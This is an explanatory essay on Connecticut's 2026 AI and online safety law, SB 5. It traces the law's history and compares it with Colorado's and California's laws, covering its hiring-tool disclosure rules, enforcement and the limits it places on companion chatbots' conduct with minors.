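# Connecticut's SB 5 and the 2026 patchwork of state AI laws

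## How Connecticut came to pass SB 5

SB 5 is a Connecticut law on artificial intelligence and online platforms, which Governor Ned Lamont approved on May 27, 2026. It is officially Public Act 26-15, "An Act Concerning Online Safety". It is also called the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, which State Representative Hubert Delany shortens to "C.A.R.T. Act" in the Office of Governor Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026).

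The enacted text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), has 39 sections on 74 pages. It puts duties on employers that use software to help decide whom to hire or dismiss, on companies that run companion chatbots, on developers of the largest AI models, on makers of widely used image, audio and video generators, and on social media platforms with users under 18. Much of the rest concerns the state's own activities, such as an online AI academy and a yearly inventory of the AI its agencies use.

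People usually compare SB 5 with Colorado's laws because the two states worked from much the same draft in 2024. That year Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first broad state law on high-risk AI, and took much of its wording from SB 2, a Connecticut bill that never passed. By mid-2026, Colorado's legislature had repealed SB 24-205 before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower act, SB 26-189.

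### Who makes these rules, and what kinds there are

AI law in the United States comes mostly from the states because Congress has passed no general AI statute. A state legislature can regulate hiring, consumer sales and business conduct within its borders unless federal law displaces its rules, which lawyers call preemption. States also wrote their own data privacy laws, one after another, when Congress could not agree on a bill. A company with applicants in five states may therefore have to follow five sets of rules. The Trump administration prefers a single federal framework and issued an executive order in December 2025 to pursue one, as the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins notes in its alert on SB 5. Connecticut and Colorado both passed AI legislation after that order.

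Most of these laws divide duties between a developer and a deployer. If a hospital in Hartford buys software that ranks job applicants, the company that built the software is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. The division matters because the developer knows what data it trained the software on and how it tested it, while the hospital knows what the job is and who is applying. A law that puts duties on the hospital therefore usually requires the developer to provide the information the hospital needs to carry them out.

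The duties are broadly of two kinds, risk mandates and disclosure rules. A risk mandate would require the hospital to check for harm in advance, for instance whether the ranking pushes older applicants down, and then do something about what it finds. The written study of such a check is called an impact assessment. A disclosure rule would require the hospital to tell applicants that software will rank them, and on what data, but not to test or change anything. The hospital could tell everyone about a badly biased tool and keep using it without breaking the disclosure rule, though ordinary discrimination law would still apply. A disclosure rule costs less to comply with, but it only helps if somebody acts on the information, whether that is the applicant, a lawyer or the state's attorney general. A risk mandate doesn't depend on that, but it is only as good as the tests that companies run.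 A legislature can put both in one act, and SB 5 contains some of each.

### SB 2 in 2024 and 2025

Senator James Maroney, Senate chair of the legislature's General Law Committee, was the main author of SB 2. The 2024 version was a risk mandate covering "high-risk" systems. A system was high-risk if it "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision", according to a summary by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank. Consequential decisions determine whether a person gets something important, such as a job, a loan or a place to live.

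The central provision of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 2* (2024) was a duty of care. It required every developer, from July 1, 2025, to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Such discrimination occurs when the use of an AI system results in unlawful differential treatment of a group the law protects, or in an unlawful difference in effect on that group.

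"Reasonable care" is vague, so the bill gave developers a specific way to show it. If a developer had followed the bill's instructions, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. In practice, this made the instructions the central part of the bill. One of them, in another printing of the General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 2*, barred a developer from selling or licensing a high-risk system without giving the deployer a statement of the system's intended uses, with supporting documentation.

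The bill also required deployers to carry out impact assessments and adopt policies for managing risk, according to *Public, Industry Debate Sweeping AI Bill*, an account by CBIA, the state's main business association. The privacy group EPIC, which wanted the bill to go further, writes that deployers had to tell consumers when they used AI for a consequential decision and report to the Attorney General if they discovered that their system had discriminated.

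The Senate passed SB 2 on April 24, 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Connecticut Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence (SB 2) including Testing Requirements*. Lamont opposed it, and the House never voted on it.

The text still made its way to Colorado. Maroney had been convening a group of legislators from many states to compare drafts, partly to avoid incompatible state laws. Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado senator who sponsored SB 24-205, was a member. Colorado passed that bill in May 2024, weeks after the Senate vote in Hartford, and the two bills are clearly similar. Colorado's act also covers developers and deployers, high-risk systems and consequential decisions. It includes the duty of reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and the presumption in favour of companies that comply with its requirements.

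Maroney tried again in 2025. The committee version kept the duty of care and extended it to "integrators", companies that build somebody else's AI system into their own products. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a staff analysis dated April 9, lists that duty first. The office's second analysis, written five weeks later after the Senate had amended the bill, begins instead with requirements that deployers of high-risk systems make disclosures, let people correct wrong information, and let them appeal adverse decisions.

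Connecticut's move towards disclosure began a year before SB 5, in the chamber that supported the bill.

The amended SB 2 still failed. The Senate passed it on May 14, 2025, but the House adjourned without voting on it, according to a later update to *Connecticut Proposes Groundbreaking AI Regulation* (2024) by the auditing company BABL AI. Ogletree Deakins reports that Lamont had threatened a veto.

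### SB 5 before and after the Senate amendment

In February 2026 the General Law Committee started again with a bill under a new number and title. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute for S.B. No. 5* (2026) preserves the early draft's statement of purpose, which lists an Artificial Intelligence Policy Office with its own director and an "Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program". Neither was in the committee's version when it reached the Senate on April 2.

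That version, also printed as the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), had no general duty of care, but it did give individuals several specific rights. An employer that rejected an applicant with the help of an automated decision tool had to state the main reasons, including how much the tool's output had contributed. If the output was based on personal data that the applicant had not supplied, the applicant could examine the data and correct mistakes. Parents could sue the operator of a companion chatbot that broke the rules protecting minors.

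On April 21 the Senate adopted Amendment A, which, in the Connecticut General Assembly's printing, replaces everything after the enacting clause with new text. The House later accepted the amendment unchanged, so it is in effect the act. Commentary on SB 5 from early April describes the earlier text.

One of the two most notable removals was the safe harbour programme. According to *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's analysis of the committee version, a business using AI could have joined a programme approved by the Department of Consumer Protection and possibly run by a private company. The law would have deemed a business that followed the programme's guidelines compliant with the state's data privacy act and its general statute on unfair trade practices. Since the state enforces most of SB 5 through the unfair trade practices statute,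 this could have been a very large exemption.

The Senate also replaced the rules on synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has produced or altered. The committee version required developers to mark such content, except pure text, so that consumers could tell it was synthetic by the time they first saw it. The Senate version instead requires companies whose generators have more than a million users a month to embed metadata about a file's origin in the file, so far as this is commercially and technically reasonable. Viewers can check the metadata, but the rule doesn't require a visible label.

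The amendment also added a pilot programme for independent verification, under which the state may approve up to five outside organisations to assess AI models against safety standards. The programme somewhat resembles the safe harbour but is much weaker. A company can offer its verification as evidence when a private party sues it for injury or property damage, but cannot use it against the Attorney General. The Senate also added a long section on social media, which restricts personalised feeds for users under 18 unless a parent consents. It also required state agencies to complete an impact assessment when they acquire AI technology, so SB 5 did keep a risk mandate, though one that binds the government and not private employers.

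The change that matters most to employers is in the definition of a covered hiring tool. The committee version defined an "automated employment-related decision process" as any computational process whose output affected a decision and was more than a trivial factor in it. Its examples included software that scans résumés for particular terms, aims job advertisements at chosen groups, or analyses a candidate's face or voice in an online interview. It defined a "substantial factor" as one that helped in making the decision and was *capable of* altering the outcome.

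The enacted text uses the term "automated employment-related decision technology". It no longer includes the list of examples or counts recruiting as a type of covered decision. The tool must process personal data, and its output must be a substantial factor in the decision, now defined as one that "meaningfully alters the outcome".

Suppose the hospital's software scores 200 applicants, but a recruiter reads every application and mostly makes the same decisions she would have made without the scores. The committee's wording probably covered the scores, because they could have changed the result. Under the enacted wording, the hospital can argue that they didn't change it.

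The amendment also cut back what the applicant gets. It removed the statement of reasons and the chance to inspect and correct data. (A separate privacy bill, SB 4, included a right to correct data behind an employment denial when its committee reported it, which may have made the loss easier to accept.) The notice that an employer must give beforehand became more detailed, since it now has to name the product and give the categories and sources of the data. But the committee's version had made withholding such a notice a discriminatory practice, so an applicant could complain to the state's human rights commission. The act instead makes it an unfair trade practice, which only the Attorney General can enforce.

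The committee's version of SB 5 would have required large AI developers to investigate employees' anonymous reports of catastrophic danger and to act immediately to eliminate any danger they confirmed. The enacted version requires developers to provide a channel for such reports, update the employee who made one, and share the reports with officers and directors quarterly, but it doesn't require them to eliminate the danger. It also omits parents' right to sue over chatbots, which an earlier version included.

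The amendment weakened some parts of the bill but expanded others. It made the rules on how chatbots may behave with minors longer and more specific, for example on manipulative tricks to keep a child talking, and it added a section on social media. The cuts were mainly to duties to explain or correct particular decisions, and to the ways private people could enforce the law themselves.

### The stricter bill on workers

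Connecticut was also considering a much tougher bill, SB 435, which came from the Labor and Public Employees Committee and reached the Senate on April 2, the same day as SB 5. SB 435, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026), required notices and statements of reasons much like those in the committee version of SB 5, and added a risk mandate based on bias audits and human review.

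Before using an automated decision tool, and every year afterwards, an employer would have had to hire an independent auditor for a bias audit, a statistical test of whether the tool treats some groups worse than others. The state's Labor Commissioner would have approved the auditors and received the results. If an audit found a disparate impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on a protected group, the employer would have had to stop using the tool unless it had made corrections that the commissioner approved.

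SB 435 also prohibited employers from making an employment decision with such a tool without review by a trained person who could overrule it. Workers who lost out could appeal and sue, and the employer and the developer would share liability, whatever their contract said. The bill also covered workplace surveillance, scheduling and productivity monitoring, and SB 5 expressly excludes the last two.

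Almost none of this became law. SB 5 does contain a modest expansion of the yearly inventory of AI in state agencies, closely similar to the one in SB 435, but it leaves out the audits, the human review and the right to sue. Ogletree Deakins, writing for employers after the signing, lists a bias audit among the things they may want to consider, which implies that the act doesn't require one every year. Senator Julie Kushner, who chaired the labor committee and reported SB 435 out of it, put her name to Amendment A. That suggests that supporters of the stricter bill had settled for what could pass, though it doesn't prove it.

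### The votes, the signature and the dates

SB 5 passed both chambers by wide margins, according to LegiScan's record of the bill, *CT SB00005* (2026). The General Law Committee approved its version 21–0 in March, and the Judiciary and Appropriations Committees followed with votes of 33–7 and 41–12. The Senate passed the amended bill 32–4 on April 21, and the House passed it 131–17 on May 1. Each floor total exceeds the number of Democrats in that chamber, so some Republicans must have voted for the bill, though only one is listed as a sponsor.

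The Senate passed SB 2 twice, but the House and the governor were obstacles to its becoming law. In 2026, both approved SB 5, which left out SB 2's duty of care.

Lamont signed the bill on May 27, 2026, according to the act itself, which records "Approved May 27, 2026". Law-firm alerts and trackers give three different dates for the signing. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act Concerning Online Safety (Public Act 26-15)*, for example, has May 11. The bill received its public act number that day, but it did not reach Lamont until May 14, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's bill history. The governor's press release came out in June, which probably added to the confusion.

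The act does not take effect all at once. Some administrative parts, such as the AI academy and the working group, began by July 1, 2026. The main dates after that are these:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| October 1, 2026 | Notices for paid AI subscriptions; protection for whistleblowers at AI developers; metadata in AI-generated media; use of an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim; employers must say whether mass layoffs are related to AI |
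| January 1, 2027 | Rules for companion chatbots; deadline for large AI developers to set up anonymous reporting |
| July 1, 2027 | Verification pilot; work on a plan for a "sandbox" in which companies could test products under lighter rules |
| October 1, 2027 | Notices to applicants and employees about automated decision tools |
| January 1, 2028 | Limits on personalised feeds for minors, with mental health warnings |

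Under the hiring rules, the duty to notify applicants applies to an employer that deploys a tool on or after October 1, 2027. The sections containing these rules take effect a year earlier, on October 1, 2026, but employers don't owe applicants a notice from that date.

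## What SB 5 requires when software helps decide who is hired or fired

SB 5's hiring rules are mostly disclosure rules. An employer that lets software influence a decision about a worker or applicant has to tell that person beforehand, and the company that made the software has to supply the facts for the notice. Those duties begin in October 2027. Two other provisions already apply. An employer can't use its software as a defense against a discrimination claim, and an employer that files a mass layoff notice has to tell the state whether the layoffs relate to AI.

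### Which tools and decisions count

As enacted, SB 5 covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that is a substantial factor in an employment-related decision. The technology doesn't have to be AI. The law exempts software such as spreadsheets, calculators, databases and spellcheckers, but only if it doesn't make or materially influence the decision. A shop owner whose spreadsheet adds up points for experience and rejects applicants who score below 60 is probably using a covered tool. The law sets no minimum employer size, so a shop with five staff has the same duties as a national chain.

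Employment-related decisions include hiring, promoting, disciplining or dismissing someone, renewing their employment, choosing them for training or an apprenticeship, and setting their terms and conditions. A decision counts only if the employer bases it on the individual's personal data, so closing a whole branch because of poor sales would not count.

The act excludes tools whose use is incidental to a decision, presumably including video software used for interviews. It also excludes minor changes to a person's tasks or hours, as well as decisions about health and safety, scheduling and planning, and productivity monitoring. For example, software that cuts a cashier from 38 hours a week to 12 can cost her more income than a missed promotion would, but her employer owes her no notice because this is a scheduling decision.

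The act's exclusion for productivity monitoring can be read two ways. A warehouse might use software that times each packer and recommends dismissing the slowest 5%. Discharge is on the act's list of covered decisions, but the act excludes "any such decision" made with respect to productivity monitoring. Because "such" refers back to that list, the warehouse could argue that firing someone over monitored output falls outside the act. On a narrower reading, the exclusion covers only decisions about the monitoring itself, such as whom to track and how closely. The warehouse could then track packers without notice but would still have to give notice to fire them. The narrower reading fits better with a law that lists discharge by name, but the wording doesn't rule out the broader one, which would remove a large share of automated firing from the act.

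A factor is substantial only if it "meaningfully alters the outcome", and the act doesn't define "meaningfully". An employer must give notice before the decision, but whether notice is required depends on how the software's output affects the result, so the employer can't be sure in advance. The cautious approach is to notify everyone, which takes little extra effort once the notice is written. An employer that skips the notice is relying on being able to show later that the scores didn't change the result.

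That would be hard to show in many ordinary cases. If a recruiter reads applications in the order the software ranks them and stops after finding ten good ones, the ranking has determined whose applications she read, though she may feel that she made every decision herself.

### What the developer and the employer each owe

The developer has to give the employer all the information the employer needs for its own notices, but only if the tool was marketed, configured, sold or licensed for influencing employment decisions. A recruiter who pastes 50 résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best ten is probably using a covered tool, but the chatbot's maker did not sell it for that purpose. The maker therefore does not have to give her employer that information, and the employer has to work out for itself what to put in the notice.

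A developer may take over the employer's notice duties through a binding contract that clearly sets out which duties it has assumed. Both sections on notices make an exception for such contracts, which suggests that the employer is no longer responsible for the duties it has handed over. The act doesn't specify who is liable if the developer then fails to send the notices. The Paul Hastings law firm alert *Connecticut's New AI Law Mandates Disclosure of Automated Employment-Related Decision Technology* (Evans, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether developers will volunteer to take on these duties, perhaps as a selling point.

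The employer has to give two kinds of notice. First, if it uses a covered tool that interacts with people, such as a chatbot that conducts first interviews, it has to tell them in plain language that they are interacting with such a tool. It may skip this notice if that would be obvious to a reasonable person. A chatbot that only answers questions about parking or pay dates isn't covered, since it doesn't influence a decision.

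The other notice is more substantial. It has to be in writing, it has to come before the decision, and it has to disclose:

1. that the employer has deployed a covered tool
2. the tool's purpose and the nature of the decision
3. the tool's trade name
4. the categories of personal data it will analyse, and how it will assess them in reaching a decision
5. the sources of those data
6. the employer's contact information

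SB 5 sets no minimum time between the notice and the decision. A paragraph on the application form would comply, and the text appears to allow an email sent an hour before the rejection. The plain-language requirement appears only in the section on interactive tools.

SB 5 doesn't require anyone to disclose a trade secret or other information that state or federal law protects. A company that withholds information on this ground must notify the person it is withholding it from and give the basis for doing so. The legislature's staff analysis describes this as a notice to the employee or applicant, but the enacted wording also covers a developer that withholds information from an employer. This may turn out to be the common case, because the developer usually knows how the tool weighs a career gap or a short tenure and the employer usually doesn't. If the developer treats those weights as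 a trade secret, the employer has little to write under the fourth item, and SB 5 has no procedure for an applicant to challenge the claim.

### When the notices start

The notice duties apply to an employer that "deploys" a covered tool, meaning puts it into use, on or after October 1, 2027. An employer that installed its screening software in 2025 might argue that it deployed the software too early to be covered. Evans and colleagues read the duties as covering any use of a tool from that date on. Their reading seems better because the section on written notices refers to deploying a tool to generate an output about a particular employee or applicant, which an employer does each time it uses the tool. The other reading would also exempt most of the software now on the market for as long as employers kept it.

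The Connecticut Attorney General, who will enforce the rules, has added some confusion about the date. The office's September 16 advisory, *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026), lists written notice from employers that use AI in employment decisions among the new rights beginning on October 1, 2026, and doesn't mention the extra year. Someone who applied for a job in Hartford in November 2026 and received no notice had no complaint under this part of SB 5.

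### An applicant ranked 140th of 200

A clothing retailer in New Haven might advertise for an assistant manager in March 2028 and receive 200 applications. Its screening software ranks them, a recruiter reads the top 20, and the retailer rejects everyone else. If an applicant is ranked 140th, the ranking is almost certainly a substantial factor in her rejection, because nobody read her application and nothing else determined the outcome.

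When she applied, she would have received something like this:

> We use software called ShelfRank to help us decide whom to interview and hire as assistant manager. ShelfRank will compare your work history, qualifications, questionnaire answers and the hours you can work with the requirements of the job, and give your application a score. It ranks everyone who applies, and we use the ranking to choose whom to interview and reject the other applicants. Your work history and qualifications come from your résumé and from a company that keeps employment records, and the rest comes from your application form. You can contact our Hiring Office with any questions at [address and telephone number].

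This notice covers all six items. The sentence about comparing her data with the job's requirements is the vaguest, and it is unclear whether it is detailed enough, because SB 5 doesn't specify how much detail is required. A more useful notice might have disclosed that ShelfRank deducts points for any gap of more than six months between jobs. If the developer claimed the scoring method as a trade secret, the retailer could instead tell her that it was withholding the method and why.

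Two weeks later she gets an email thanking her for her interest. SB 5 doesn't entitle her to anything more. In particular:

- The retailer doesn't have to give her its reasons, or her rank, or her score, or even confirm that the ranking was why it rejected her.
- She can't see or correct the data. If the records company has confused her with somebody whom a previous employer sacked for theft, the error can stay there and sink her next application too.
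- She can't appeal.
- Nobody at the retailer has to read her application, before or after the rejection, and she had no right to opt out of the ranking at the start.

The notice may still help her. She knows that the retailer used outside employment records, so if she has had trouble with such records before, she could write to the Hiring Office before it decides, though it doesn't have to reply. She also knows the product's name, so if other applicants or a journalist find that ShelfRank treats some group badly, she can connect that with her own rejection, which she couldn't have done from the email alone.

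The Senate removed a correction right from the bill. Testimony in the committee's report (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) had compared that right to the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets consumers dispute the information behind a credit decision. Colorado's 2026 act includes a similar right.

The Connecticut Attorney General's September advisory doesn't list a right to correction among the new rights in SB 4, the separate privacy bill that became law the same month as SB 5, though the list isn't exhaustive.

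### Where the alerts go wrong

A reader could easily come away with a different picture of SB 5. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, an alert that the law firm Holland & Knight published six days after the signing, credit the act with several rights that it doesn't contain. Nearly all of them match the committee's version, as the Connecticut General Assembly's staff analysis of April 2 describes it, so the likeliest explanation is that they worked from the wrong text. Here are their main points on employment, with the safe harbour for businesses that use AI:

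| In the alert | In the enacted text |
|---|---|
| The notice before a decision mentions a right to opt out of profiling | Not among the six items |
| After an adverse decision, the employer gives the principal reasons and the tool's part in them | No such duty |
| The applicant can examine and correct her data | No such right |
| A factor is substantial if it helps in the decision and is capable of altering the outcome | It has to alter the outcome meaningfully |
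| Employers have 60 days to cure a violation | Only if the Attorney General offers it, and only for violations up to December 31, 2027 |
| The state may not use AI to impair its employees' union contracts | The Senate removed this |
| Businesses that use AI can join a safe harbour programme | The Senate removed this too |
| No appeal, no risk assessment and no private lawsuit over the hiring rules | Correct |

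The last row matters for anyone who has heard that SB 5 requires risk assessments. Only state agencies have to carry them out.

Even the Connecticut General Assembly's staff analysis of the amended bill contains leftover wording. It introduces the six items with "If the decision is not adverse", which suggests that a different notice applies to rejections. The enacted text has no such condition, and one would make little sense because the employer has to send the notice before it decides.

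### What happens if the employer sends no notice

If the retailer had not sent the notice, the applicant could not sue over the omission. Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 5's hiring rules, and the part of the trade practices statute that normally allows private suits does not apply to them.

An applicant who gets no notice would probably never find out that software ranked her. SB 5's hiring sections don't require employers to register their tools, keep records of them or report anything to the state. The Attorney General would have to learn of a missing notice from an insider, from a careless developer or by investigating. This is a general weakness of relying on notices, because the people best placed to complain are those who received one.

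The penalties come from the existing statute. A court can impose up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, according to FindLaw's *Connecticut General Statutes § 42-110o*, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known it was breaking the law. The penalty for defying an injunction is up to $25,000 per violation, according to Justia's *Connecticut General Statutes Section 42-110o* (2023). The hiring sections don't specify how to count violations. But the employer owes the notice to each applicant, so the Attorney General could plausibly count each missing notice as a violation, and the maximum for the retailer's 200 applicants would then be $1 million. If a court treated the whole recruitment round as one violation, the maximum would be $5,000, which might not deter a large chain.

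For violations through the end of 2027, the Attorney General may first send a notice of violation and allow 60 days to cure it, if that seems possible. The committee's version had no end date for this option. Because the notice duties begin on October 1, 2027, the option covers only their first three months. It is also unclear what would count as a cure. The retailer can start notifying new applicants, but it can't give someone advance notice of a decision it has already made.

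The Connecticut General Assembly's fiscal note on the amended bill estimates that the Attorney General's office will need seven more people to enforce it: three assistant attorneys general, two IT analysts, a programme manager and a paralegal. It puts the cost at $483,556 in the fiscal year ending in June 2027, which counts only nine months of work, and $628,075 in the year after. Fringe benefits add $193,859 and $258,479. The estimate covers SB 5's rules on AI subscriptions, whistleblowers, companion chatbots and AI-generated media as well as those on hiring. Three more lawyers is not many for all of that and for every employer in Connecticut that uses a covered tool. This staffing will probably lead to a few prominent cases against large employers or developers and little routine checking of small ones.

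### Discrimination claims

The applicant has a stronger position if she thinks the ranking was discriminatory. Connecticut law already prohibited employers from refusing to hire people, dismissing them or giving them worse terms because of characteristics such as race, age, sex or disability. Since October 1, 2026, an employer's use of a covered tool has not been a defence to a complaint of such discrimination, and a parallel section applies the same rule to sexual orientation and civil union status. The applicant can take either kind of complaint to the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities herself.

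Blaming the software was probably never a good defence. Testimony in the committee's report described these provisions as clarifying that discriminatory automated decisions are illegal, and the provisions, according to the fiscal note, should cost nothing. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer interviewed in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), similarly says that courts have let claims proceed against software vendors, as in the case against Workday, but that the employer remains responsible for the outcome. SB 5 rules out that defence. From October 2027, an employer that blames the software will also be admitting that the software shaped the decision, and therefore that a notice was due.

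The same sections allow the commission or a court to consider evidence of anti-bias testing, including the quality, recency and scope of the tests, their results, and the employer's response. Suppose the applicant is 58 and suspects that ShelfRank marks down long careers. If the retailer tested the software for age bias the year before and found none, it can present the results. The results would help her instead if they showed that people over 50 ranked lower and the retailer kept using the software anyway. Evans and colleagues expect this evidence to matter mostly in disparate impact claims, which concern practices that disadvantage one group more than others, whether or not the employer intended it.

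The testimony called such testing a defence, but under the enacted wording it is only evidence, which the commission may find unconvincing. The Senate also weakened the provision in a way that favours employers that don't test. The committee version would have required the commission or court to consider any evidence, "or lack of evidence", of testing, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis. The enacted version allows them to consider evidence of testing but doesn't require it, and it no longer mentions a lack of evidence. The applicant can still argue that the retailer never checked its software, but SB 5 doesn't direct anyone to give that weight.

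So employers have a reason to test but no duty to, whereas New York City requires a yearly bias audit. The more likely they think a complaint is, the stronger that reason becomes. CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) warns of increased litigation risk and also describes the business association's efforts to narrow the hiring provisions. The notice rules can't produce private lawsuits directly, but they might do so indirectly. From late 2027, many more rejected applicants will know that software assessed them, and some will ask a lawyer whether it did so fairly. If that leads to lawsuits, employers would have more reason to test, even though the legislature declined to require it.

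She would still have to decide whether to complain without knowing her rank, her score or the retailer's reasons. She might learn these once a case was under way, but many people won't start a case based only on a suspicion.

### Mass layoffs

A separate provision of SB 5 covers large layoffs, whether or not software chose who was dismissed. The federal WARN Act requires employers with 100 or more full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff to several recipients, including the state labour department. Since October 1, 2026, employers filing this notice in Connecticut have also had to tell the department whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI or to another technological change.

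Many layoffs are too small to require a WARN notice. According to *WARN*, the Connecticut Department of Labor's guide for employers, a layoff of 50 to 499 full-time workers requires notice if they make up at least 33% of the workforce at one site. An insurer with 400 full-time staff at a Hartford site would have to file a notice if it dismissed 150 of them. If it dismissed 60 from across the office because AI now handled routine claims, it generally would not have to file, and so would not have to disclose anything about AI.

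The act doesn't explain what "related to" means. Replacing call centre staff with a chatbot clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a company that cuts its marketing team to pay for AI investment would have to answer yes. A publisher that lays off staff after losing readers to another company's chatbot could probably answer no, since the question concerns the employer's own use of AI. Depending on how the department words its form, a yes might refer to AI or to some other technology, such as a new conveyor belt.

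SB 5 leaves the form to the Labor Commissioner. In late November 2026, nearly two months after the duty began, the Connecticut Department of Labor still told employers to include the site, the dates, the number of workers and a contact. Its instructions had no item on AI and no link to a form for it. The layoff section has no penalty of its own and doesn't require employers to tell the workers. California's SB 951 does require notice to employees, starting in July 2027, according to Giella. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) dates that law's signing to September 30.

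New York began requiring employers to disclose AI-related layoffs in 2025, and Giella reports that no notice there has cited AI in the year since. It seems more likely that employers aren't reporting these layoffs than that there are none, because employers elsewhere do cite AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributes 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total. Goldfarb thinks that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." Giella mentions no Connecticut filing that cites AI.

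The legislature seems to have expected the filings not to be enough. SB 5 also commissions a study from the University of Connecticut, due by January 1, 2027, on how the state could track AI-related layoffs and what further data its agencies would need to collect.

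## SB 5's rules for chatbots, AI developers and platforms, beside California's

Outside hiring, SB 5 relies much less on notices. For example, companies that run companion chatbots must stop them from flirting with children, and social media platforms need a parent's consent to personalise a child's feed.

The table sorts all 39 sections of the act, as the Connecticut General Assembly printed it, by the main thing each one does. "Conduct ban" includes duties to prevent something, and "study" includes the plans, pilots and courses that the state runs itself.

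| Sections | Subject | Main kind | Can an injured person sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terms of paid AI subscriptions | Disclosure | No |
| 2 | Whistleblowers at large AI developers | Conduct ban | Not addressed |
| 4–6 | Companion chatbots | Conduct ban, with some disclosure | No, though section 6 is less explicit |
| 7–12 | Notices about hiring tools | Disclosure | No |
| 13–14 | Discrimination through hiring tools | Conduct ban | Yes, by complaint to the human rights commission |
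| 15 | Data on the origin of AI-generated media | Disclosure | No |
| 26 | Mass layoffs | Disclosure | Not addressed |
| 37–38 | AI in state agencies | Duty to assess, with some disclosure | Not addressed |
| 39 | Minors' feeds and warnings | Conduct ban, with some disclosure | Possibly |
| 3, 16–25, 27–36 | Sandbox plan, AI academy, working group, verification pilot and others | Study | Does not arise |

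The last row accounts for 21 of the 39 sections. In the other 18, the disclosure rules mostly protect adults as workers and customers, while the bans mostly protect children. No section requires a private company to assess its own product for harm, but a law California adopted in September 2026 requires such assessments for chatbots that children use.

### Which chatbots count

SB 5's chatbot rules begin on January 1, 2027. They cover AI with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. California's first chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its definition, in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), is nearly the same but also requires that the system be capable of meeting a user's social needs.

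Both definitions cover much more than apps that offer a virtual girlfriend. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect California's definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a system can do, not what the company built it for. SB 5 probably covers those chatbots too, since it leaves out California's condition about social needs.

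But SB 5 has more exceptions than SB 243. Both leave out customer service bots and video game characters that can only talk about the game. SB 5 also leaves out narrow teaching tools and any tool that deals with one discrete topic, unless its primary function is to discuss mental health. A company that only supplies the underlying model is exempt too. If a start-up builds a companion app on a model licensed from OpenAI, only the start-up has to comply, because OpenAI doesn't solely decide how the app works.

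### Crisis protocols and reminders

Some of the chatbot rules protect users of every age. The operator (the company that provides or runs the chatbot) must have a protocol that uses evidence-based methods to detect when a user clearly expresses a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence. The chatbot then has to refer the user to help, including the 988 crisis line. If the user expresses such a risk again, it has to refer them to mental health services, following clinical best practice. The operator must also have measures to keep the chatbot from encouraging any of these acts, and must post the protocol on its website.

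SB 243 requires a similar protocol for suicide and self-harm, though not for violence against others. From July 2027 it also requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made, and California will publish the data. Connecticut won't collect such figures, so outsiders there will be able to read a protocol but will find it hard to tell whether it detects anyone.

If a chatbot would lead a reasonable person to believe that it was human, its operator must remind users that they are talking to AI. Users under 18 must get a reminder every hour, and adults every three hours. The operator can instead display a line of text throughout the conversation. Most operators will probably prefer that, since they can then treat all users alike without knowing their ages.

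SB 243 was stricter about children on this point. It required operators to tell a user they knew to be a minor that the chatbot was AI, even if no one could have mistaken it for a person, and to remind the minor every three hours to take a break.

### What chatbots may not do with children

SB 5's strictest chatbot rules protect users under 18. They apply if the operator knows that it is dealing with a minor or has reason to think so. The operator then needs measures to prevent the chatbot from:

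- encouraging self-harm, violence, disordered eating, or unlawful use of alcohol or drugs
- discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or a suitable adult
- engaging in any romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction
- offering mental health services, unless the company designed it for that purpose and meets several conditions, such as following clinical best practice
- using manipulative techniques to keep the child talking

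The act lists eight such techniques. One is simulating loneliness when a child wants to leave, as when a 14-year-old types that she is going to bed and the chatbot replies that it will be lonely until she comes back. Others include excessive praise, encouraging a child to keep things from their parents, and telling a child that they have to buy something to maintain the relationship.

These rules restrict how a product behaves, and notifying the child or her parents would not satisfy them. But the rules have two weak points.

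A manipulative technique counts only if it is "intended to extend interaction". If a chatbot flatters children because its developer trained it on users' ratings, and users rated flattery highly, the operator could argue that nobody intended the flattery to extend interaction. The list ends with a catch-all about optimising engagement in ways that disregard the other bans. This might cover the case, but a court would have to decide.

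The other is the standard of care. An operator's measures have to "meet or exceed industry standards", but the act doesn't name any, so an operator may be able to comply by doing little if most others do the same. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) describes a stricter rule, a prohibition on giving minors a chatbot that is capable of these things. The enacted text instead requires preventive measures, so one bad reply wouldn't prove a violation by itself.

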